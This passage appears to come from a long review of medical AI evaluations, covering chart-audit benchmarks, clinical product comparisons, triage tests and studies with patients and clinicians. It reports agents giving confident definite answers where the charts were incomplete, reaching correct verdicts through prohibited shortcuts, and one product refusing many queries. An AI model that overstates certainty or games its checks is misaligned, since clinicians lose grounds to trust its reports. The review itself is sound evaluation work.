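*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on audits of patients' charts, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Clinicians developed 25 scenarios, and the team applied each to 30 real patients from one US medical centre, for a total of 750 cases. Some charts do not settle the question, so the agent must choose among four answers: yes, no, indeterminate because data are missing, or indeterminate because the evidence is medically ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest.

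In one case, a patient with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, came into hospital confused. Confusion of this kind usually has a trigger, and the systems found that the patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears toxins from the blood, which was one. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and nobody had tested it for infection. In a shorter account for the company Scale AI, also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) call such an infection the most dangerous possible trigger. The reference answer was that data were missing, because the auditor had to determine both whether there was a trigger and whether the hospital had checked for the likely ones.

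Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them reported no infection in the fluid. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the gap in the investigation but still answered no. The three systems that gave the correct verdict met none of the criteria for a sound investigation, so their reports gave readers little reason to trust that verdict.

Over the full set, every system was more likely to answer yes or no when the reference answer was indeterminate (21% to 55% of cases) than to call a question indeterminate when the record settled it (7% to 17%).

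Despite these error rates, Claude Opus 5 deferred slightly more often than the reference did. The published percentages imply that about 150 of the 750 cases were indeterminate and 600 were not. Claude Opus 5 wrongly committed in 32.0% of the first group, or 48 cases, and wrongly deferred in 10.5% of the second, or 63 cases, so it deferred about 165 times in total. Much of its difficulty was in telling which cases could be decided from the record, and an instruction to be more cautious would not fix that. GPT-5.5 deferred less often than the reference, so caution might help it more.

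#### Correct verdicts from prohibited shortcuts

The clinicians also listed shortcuts that an auditor must not take, such as inferring that something happened from an administrative code alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst system on this measure, used at least one prohibited shortcut in one in five of the runs that ended in a correct verdict. GPT-5.5 did so in about one in sixteen. Gemini's accuracy of 72.7% was close to the leaders', but it fell to 57.9% when Chatrath and colleagues counted only correct verdicts reached without a shortcut.

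GPT-5.5's lead is less certain than it looks, because the same model helped set the reference answers and judged the investigations. Three systems, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the reference answers by majority vote, and clinicians settled the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. The reference matched a clinician's verdict in 64 of 70 sampled cases with a majority, and all six disagreements were among the 24 cases where the vote was split. The clinicians relied on the evidence in the models' reports instead of searching the charts themselves, so they could easily miss anything that all three models had missed.

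#### What changing the setup did

Chatrath and colleagues varied the setup on a subset of 148 cases, and accuracy barely changed:

| Change | Systems tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and policies withheld | Five | Between −4.7 and +2.7 points |
| Different general-purpose harness | DeepSeek V4 Pro in three harnesses | 62.8% to 66.9% |
| Reasoning effort raised from low to high | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.6% to 72.3% |

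None of these differences was statistically significant. With so few cases, the experiments could have missed an effect of several points, but they provide no evidence that a better general-purpose harness or more computation would remove most of the errors. The result for guidelines matches the earlier experiments in which models gained little from looking up material they may already know.

Repeating the question did not reliably expose errors. In 14% to 21% of cases, the five systems tested gave the same wrong verdict on all three attempts. A hospital that ran an agent three times and trusted unanimous answers would accept all of these wrong verdicts.

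### The newest models in InclusionMed

The InclusionMed index, from November 2026, includes more recent models than most of these studies. It gives equal weight to five benchmarks. Two use no tools: HealthBench Professional and a private set of 312 difficult diagnostic cases. The other three test agents: PhysicianBench, χ-Bench and 22 computing tasks from medical research. The 22 models scored between 17.5 and 49.1 overall. Gemini 4 Argon came first, 0.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

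The index calls the average of the tool-free tests "reasoning" and the average of the agent tests "agency", and the leaders are different:

| Model | Two tool-free tests | Three agent tests | PhysicianBench | χ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2 | 45.7 | 59 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 61 | 22.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 62 | 25.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.7 | 36.1 | 46 | 16.0 |
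| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.3 | 35.4 | 40 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.4 | 42.6 | 55 | 21.3 |

A hospital that chose a model by its tool-free score would pick GPT-6 Astra, which did worse on the agent tests than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna came eighth without tools and twentieth as an agent. The software that ran the agents may explain part of the difference between the two rankings. On χ-Bench and the computing tasks, the GPT models ran in Codex, the Gemini models in Gemini CLI and all the others in Claude Code. But every model used the same software on PhysicianBench, and GPT-6 Astra still scored 16 points below Claude Fable 5.1. Each model had only one run on PhysicianBench, so gaps of a few points there mean little.

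Since the spring, the best score on PhysicianBench has risen from 46% to 62%, and the best Claude score has nearly doubled from 32%. GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.5 had at release. On χ-Bench, however, no model in the index has reached the 28.0% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored in the original study.

Cost varied far more than the scores. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same overall score, but Fable cost an average of $4.12 per task and Opus cost $1.68. Kimi K3 scored 37.9 at $1.51 per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 36.9 at $0.064. These estimates cover only the models' input and output, not charges for search and other tools.

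An overall score of 49 does not mean that a model can do half of clinical work, because only two of the five tests give partial credit and the set is hard by design. InclusionMed dropped three knowledge tests because the best models scored too high on them. None of the five tests was designed mainly to test how well models help patients. *PatientAgentBench* addresses this gap with conversations in which an agent uses tools and a patient's record, and it scores clinical safety and how well the agent handles the practical work.

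### Unreliable agents or unforgiving tests

Low overall scores on these benchmarks can mean that agents are unreliable at clinical work, or that the harness and scoring fail to capture much of what the agents can do.

On PhysicianBench, leading models pass most of the checkpoints even in the tasks they fail, so the scoring clearly misses much of their ability. The harness can also keep models from showing some of their ability, since Tang and Wang's medical harness raised the task completion rate in most of their comparisons. In CliniCARE-Bench, the tested agents did not receive the full decision rules that the three reference systems used, so some of the agents' errors may come from not knowing the clinicians' criteria.

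But agents also made serious errors that more lenient scoring would only hide. They diagnosed the wrong form of a disease after reading the right one in the chart, pressed patients who had refused, and ruled out an infection nobody had tested for. Changing the harness or the reasoning effort made little difference on the chart audits. Newer models scored higher on PhysicianBench in much the same simple harness, which suggests that the earlier models were a large part of the problem there.

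The value of partial success depends on whether a doctor checks the work and how easily they can find what is missing. An agent that completes six of seven steps could save a doctor a lot of time if the doctor can see which step is missing, but it is much less useful if the doctor has to search the whole chart again to find out. When an agent acts alone, it is reasonable to require every essential step, although a missing line in a note should count less than a wrong drug.

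It is also unclear how well people would do under the same rules. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that χ-Bench lacks a strong human baseline on all the tasks, and Chatrath and colleagues warn against reading their clinical review as a comparison of doctors with agents. Two clinicians who independently judged the same 25 audit cases from the models' reports agreed on 80% of the verdicts. Some of the gap between the best agents' scores and a perfect score may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between experts.

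## Clinical AI products compared with general models

The agents in the simulated workplaces ran in software that researchers could inspect and often change. Doctors and patients mostly use finished products, where a company has chosen the model, the sources it searches and how answers appear on the screen. Outsiders can compare these products with general models but can't inspect or change their components. Two such comparisons came out in June 2026 and reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

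### The NYU Langone study

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature and is free to verified clinicians in the US. UpToDate Expert AI is part of UpToDate, a medical reference service that charges individual users about $699 a year. In a study published in Nature Medicine on 12 June, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared both products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

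The study used 500 MedQA questions, 500 single-turn HealthBench conversations and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the 100 clinician queries without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The study included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a sixth system, so there were 1,800 ratings (100 queries × 6 systems × 3 physicians).

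The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
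| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models had search tools switched on in every run, so both they and the clinical products had access to retrieval. The general models may not have used it often, though. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 used optional drug tools on only 1% of cases.

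On MedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 got only three more questions right than OpenEvidence. For both public benchmarks, the team queried the two clinical products between September and November 2025 and the general models in February 2026. That gave the general models a few months' advantage, but it probably mattered little. The study's preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), had already reported scores of 96.2% for GPT-5 and 94.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

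The HealthBench scores depend heavily on the grading. In the preprint, where GPT-4.1 was the only grader, OpenEvidence scored 74.3 and UpToDate 75.2. With a new panel of graders, they scored 62.6 and 61.3. Both versions used answers from the same months, so the change in grading probably caused most of the drop. The general models scored well above both products under both grading methods.

The ratings of real queries are the best evidence in the study. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical products. They often disagreed about the exact score for an answer, but 89% to 95% of paired ratings were within one point of each other. The six systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful content or invented facts.

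UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence refused between 1% and 3%. If the physicians gave each refusal the minimum score of 1, UpToDate's answers to the other 81 queries averaged about 3.7, level with the general models. If the team left refusals out of the average, UpToDate's answers were weaker than the general models' answers. A doctor might prefer a refusal to a bad answer, but would still have to look elsewhere.

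OpenEvidence's lowest rating was 2.84 for clarity, and the paper concludes that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. Clarity explains only part of its deficit. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, which is still below every general model's overall score. The physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers also mention 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence, compared with two to four for each general model. These omissions are problems of content as well as presentation, although the counts are rough because the notes were sorted into categories after the fact.

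### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer objected that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models might have seen the questions in training. Another said these benchmarks partly measure how recently a model was trained, which favours companies that release new models often. The authors responded by adding the 100 real queries, which had never been public. The general models also did better on those, so earlier exposure to the questions cannot explain the whole result.

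*Benchmark bickering* (Kucharski) describes how OpenEvidence nevertheless made contamination central to its public reply. The company has used the same exam in its own publicity. In September, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA. OpenEvidence released three new production models at the same time, so the versions in both June studies are now out of date.

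The reviewer also considered the format unfair to the clinical products, because they are reference tools and a single free-text question with no follow-up suits a general chatbot better. The researchers had typed the questions into the products' web pages by hand, where hidden instructions or length limits could affect the answers, but had reached the general models through programming interfaces. They replied that neither product offered a public programming interface. They declined to match the length and layout of the answers, because clinicians see the layout too. That is a good reason when comparing products, but leaving these differences in makes the scores a poor guide to the models inside them.

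Grading was another weak point. GPT-4.1 was the original grader for a benchmark that OpenAI built, and OpenAI's own model came first on it. The NYU researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. In a panel of three, the other two can outvote a model that favours itself. But voting does not help if all three prefer the general chatbots' style, and comparing language models only with one another would not detect that. The NYU researchers accepted that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence.

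The dispute continued after publication, when OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). The company said the authors had asked for access to its system for a competing in-house product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. The preprint lists Oermann's consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini.

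### The Real-POCQi preprint

Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week, a collection they named Real-POCQi. The general models again had web search.

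For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw answers from two of the four systems, without the systems' names, and judged which was better or whether they were equal. The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, lost in 14.7% and tied in 40.3%, for a win difference of about 30 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three when physicians saw the answer text without citations.

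| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, which hurt its ratings. But OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain its lead.

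OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 of them (1.2%) completed the survey. About half already had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognized or preferred its style. Physicians without accounts also favoured it on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders, so familiarity may have enlarged the lead but does not fully explain it.

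The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, reading two answers and judging them on five qualities. Specialists can spot an obvious mistake in that time but can hardly check every dose or reference. A win difference also doesn't show how many answers were wrong, because an answer can win by being less wrong than the other.

Source quality was OpenEvidence's strongest point, and that result has some independent support. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 of its citations and could not confirm that any was fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the answers. A real reference can still accompany a wrong answer. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence's errors included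 a dangerously high drug dose and misread research.

### How the two studies could disagree

| | NYU Langone, real queries | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of queries | A hospital's private GPT | OpenEvidence |
| OpenEvidence version | February 2026, through the web page | June 2026, through a programming interface |
| Rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
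| Rival from Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored separately | Two answers compared |

Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly beat OpenEvidence in the first study and lost to it in the second, so the reversal cannot be due to newer general models. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, or its answers may have been captured better without the web page. The queries and the grading also changed.

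The source of the queries probably matters a great deal, because doctors use the tools for different jobs. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. Many Real-POCQi questions are short lookups, such as the size that distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. Feng and colleagues also removed follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation and summaries. NYU's grading instructions, by contrast, allowed for queries that asked for text in a patient's language. Each type of tool may have done better on the kind of question its own users ask.

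The queries cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the results also conflict on HealthBench questions. Feng and colleagues tested 187 of them, and physicians again preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. The two teams used different samples of the benchmark, different versions of OpenEvidence and different graders. A rubric gives credit for each item on a list, while a specialist comparing two answers may care more about whether the main recommendation is right.

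Using language models as graders may not explain the difference either. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the Real-POCQi answers, they generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, though their rankings of the rest differed. To find the cause, researchers would have to give both sets of queries to the same versions of the systems and have the same physicians grade all the answers by both methods. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, but the NYU team has released only samples of its 100.

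### A developer's test of DR. INFO

The company Synduct reported a much larger advantage over general models for its clinical assistant DR. INFO, an agent that searches medical sources before it answers. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which Synduct employees revised in February 2026, reports that DR. INFO scored 0.68 on the 1,000 conversations of HealthBench Hard. The paper compares this with published scores of 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2.

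The 22-point lead over GPT-5 is hard to interpret because Synduct did not run the GPT models itself. DR. INFO's score and the published GPT scores may reflect different graders or answer lengths, and either can change a HealthBench result by several points. Synduct also writes that the benchmark helps it find areas to improve in DR. INFO. If it adjusted the product in response to the benchmark's conversations, DR. INFO would probably score lower on new ones.

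Synduct tested its product, DR. INFO, against two others on 100 conversations from the same set. DR. INFO scored 0.72, OpenEvidence 0.49 and Pathway, another assistant for doctors, 0.48. This is a better comparison, and the difference is too large to be chance, but Synduct chose the test and had already worked with it. None of the comparisons includes DR. INFO's language model without retrieval, so DR. INFO's lead could come from its search, its instructions or the model itself.

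### Triage by ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it judged the urgency of a patient's symptoms, a study they reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 short cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The product had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

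ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option than D in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to emergencies. The 64 responses came from four cases, two about asthma attacks and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the product never chose an option that was not urgent enough. The 52% error rate is serious, but it covers only two conditions, whose danger depends on how they are developing, so it is not an estimate for emergencies in general.

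In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 cases on six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic version of each case, without the misleading reassurance. They also rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, and let the models answer either with a letter or in their own words. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

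| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Too low, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the patient's wording, the error rate on emergencies more than doubled when the models could answer freely. Every answer counted as too low was at level C. Typically, the model told the patient to be seen the same day, or to check blood sugar and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for such advice. Some of these answers may be safe, but a patient who ignores the conditional instruction and waits until evening could still come to harm.

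The effect of the format also depends on the case. On an asthma case the team wrote, three of the models recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers but in at most six of 25 when they had to pick a letter. In an earlier version of the paper, the team argued from such results that natural conversation removes the failures. They withdrew that claim after the rerun on the original cases showed the opposite effect.

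The rerun does not refute the original findings about ChatGPT Health, because the team tested general models through programming interfaces and not the product, which ran on the smaller GPT-5 mini. On the original prompt, the six general models scored 81.8% overall, slightly above the product's 80.0% on the same basic cases. ChatGPT Health had made one error across the four basic versions of the emergencies, so most of its failures on them came from variations that the rerun left out. The asthma case without test results produced errors in every format, although the physician who reviewed a sample of the answers doubted that the case required the emergency department.

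A later study of different respiratory cases, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4.7% of its responses and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among high-risk cases, the figures were 8% and 22%. Newer systems may be safer, but the cases are too different to measure any improvement.

Testing the product itself did reveal a problem with ChatGPT Health's crisis banner that a test of models alone would miss. The product can show this banner, which gives a crisis helpline, to people who mention suicide. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, Ramaswamy and colleagues saw the banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood results. The banner is part of the product's software, so choosing a better model might not fix the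 problem.

### Whether retrieval helped

A hospital choosing between products can use these results if its doctors ask similar questions and the versions on sale are still close to those tested. If the doctors mostly look up facts, the Real-POCQi result is more relevant. If they also want help with drafting, the NYU queries are probably a better match.

Neither result shows what retrieval contributed, because OpenEvidence does not disclose which model it runs on, and its rivals could also search the web. OpenEvidence's score of 3.24 on the NYU queries would mean that retrieval helped if its model would score 3.0 without it, but that retrieval hurt if the model would score 3.5. The published ratings are consistent with both possibilities, and both are plausible, since retrieval raised some scores and lowered others in experiments that kept the model constant.

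OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 with and without ChatGPT for Clinicians comes closer to isolating the effect of search because it used the same model both times, although the workspace added more than search. Outside researchers cannot run even that comparison on OpenEvidence or UpToDate. The companies would have to run the same queries with and without search and publish both sets of answers.

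## Studies with patients, the public and clinicians

The product comparisons above assess only the systems' answers, whose effect depends on what people do with them. If a system correctly tells a doctor to halve a patient's dose of an anticoagulant, the decision improves only if the doctor changes the prescription. The patient's health improves only if she takes the new dose and avoids a bleed she would otherwise have had. Researchers have measured answers, decisions and health, though rarely all in one study, and a gain in one has often not led to a gain in the next.

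### The Oxford study of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. Each participant read up to two of ten written scenarios, one of them based on bleeding around the brain. They chose a level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

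The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
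|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less |

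No chatbot group did better than the control group. All four groups chose the right level of care about equally often, 43% of the time overall. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named a relevant condition in about a third of their answers, the control group did so in about 47%.

The fall from about 95% for the models alone to 34% for people using them probably overstates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and the scoring did not penalize wrong guesses. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has many more chances to match. The question about the level of care had a single right answer, so it gives a fairer comparison. On that question, people using GPT-4o scored at least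 20 points below GPT-4o alone. The drop for Llama 3 was smaller and not statistically significant.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to cover.

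The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details.

Participants also had trouble picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

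The usual tests did not predict these failures. The team picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. The team also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores. Testing agents with simulated patients can therefore miss much of what goes wrong with real ones, though a better simulation might miss less.

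### Whether a newer model would do better

Bean and colleagues' summary of the study on their website, "chatbots still make terrible doctors", is too broad for an experiment on three models from 2024, none of them in a clinical harness. Command R+ could search the web, but its users did no better than users of the other two models. In the paper, the researchers are more careful. They describe the results as a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether gains from newer models would reach real users.

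A rough calculation shows that, in this experiment, there was more to gain from helping people recognize a relevant condition than from getting the model to mention one more often through better questioning. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, and its users named one in at most 34.5%, about half as often. If a newer model drew out the whole story and mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, but users still adopted it only half the time, they would score about 50%, close to the control group. If users had adopted every relevant condition that the 2024 models mentioned, they would have scored between 66% and 73%.

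A newer model could help with both problems by asking for the missing symptoms, as a doctor would, and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. It should also be less likely to give opposite advice to two people with the same symptoms. It can do less about a user who deliberately withholds information, as one participant did to test the chatbot, or who reads the right advice and decides not to follow it.

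The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to take the answer seriously, but they may be frightened or in pain.

### AMIE's conversations with real patients

Google's AMIE is a chatbot designed to ask patients questions. Google had previously tested it mainly with actors playing patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE talked by text with 100 real patients up to five days before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic.

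AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special medical training. Its harness keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan. AMIE uses these to choose the next question, then checks its summary with the patient before suggesting any diagnosis. Halfway through the study, the system became too slow, so the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

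Doctors later reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of them (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%) and had it first for 55 (56%). AMIE evidently got most of the information it needed from these patients. This supports the idea that a harness built for history-taking can reduce the first loss in the Oxford study, although the patients and scoring were too different for a direct comparison.

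Other doctors, who did not know which plans were AMIE's, compared its diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. However, the clinicians did not work independently of AMIE. Before the visit, they received its transcript, including its list of diagnoses, and only 16 of the 60 who returned the survey reported lacking time to read it. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis also relied on judgement, without a test to confirm it. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE would get credit for matching a diagnosis it had helped to produce.

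A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With 100 conversations, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% needing to be stopped. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it cannot show whether the conversations led to better decisions or better health.

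### An alert system in Nairobi clinics

Early trials with clinicians, now mainly of historical interest, ran into the same difficulty as the Oxford study. Bean and colleagues cite one in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic test problems than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Later studies moved to clinics, where doctors have a queue of patients and the software must fit into the visit.

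Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its first AI assistant, introduced in 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, AI Consult, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record. GPT-4o checks what the clinician has written so far, using a prompt that summarizes relevant clinical guidelines and describes Penda's clinics. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge.

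*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, effectively at random. Independent physicians then read the records of 5,666 visits and marked the errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult, with 95% confidence intervals.

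| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In the later period, clinicians with the tool made about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

#### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

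Much of Penda's work concerned timing. The developers first considered checking the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. After launch, responses slowed as more clinicians used the system at once, so the engineers rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. A slower reasoning model might have given better advice, but too late for the clinician to use it.

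Penda tracked the percentage of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first, the rate was between 35% and 40% whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, appointed a colleague in each clinic to help the others, and showed clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

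Korom and colleagues credit this coaching for the larger reductions in errors after the first month, but Penda also fixed the software during that month. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. It is eight points for treatment errors, give or take about nine, and the effect on the choice of tests shrank slightly. The fall in unresolved alerts is clearer evidence that the changes worked, but it doesn't show how much was due to coaching and how much to faster software.

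The physicians who marked the errors saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better documentation of similar care. Two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

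Penda telephoned patients eight days later, but only about 39% answered. Of those treated with the tool's help, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), possibly because they had got the drugs they wanted.

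### The randomised trial of AI Consult

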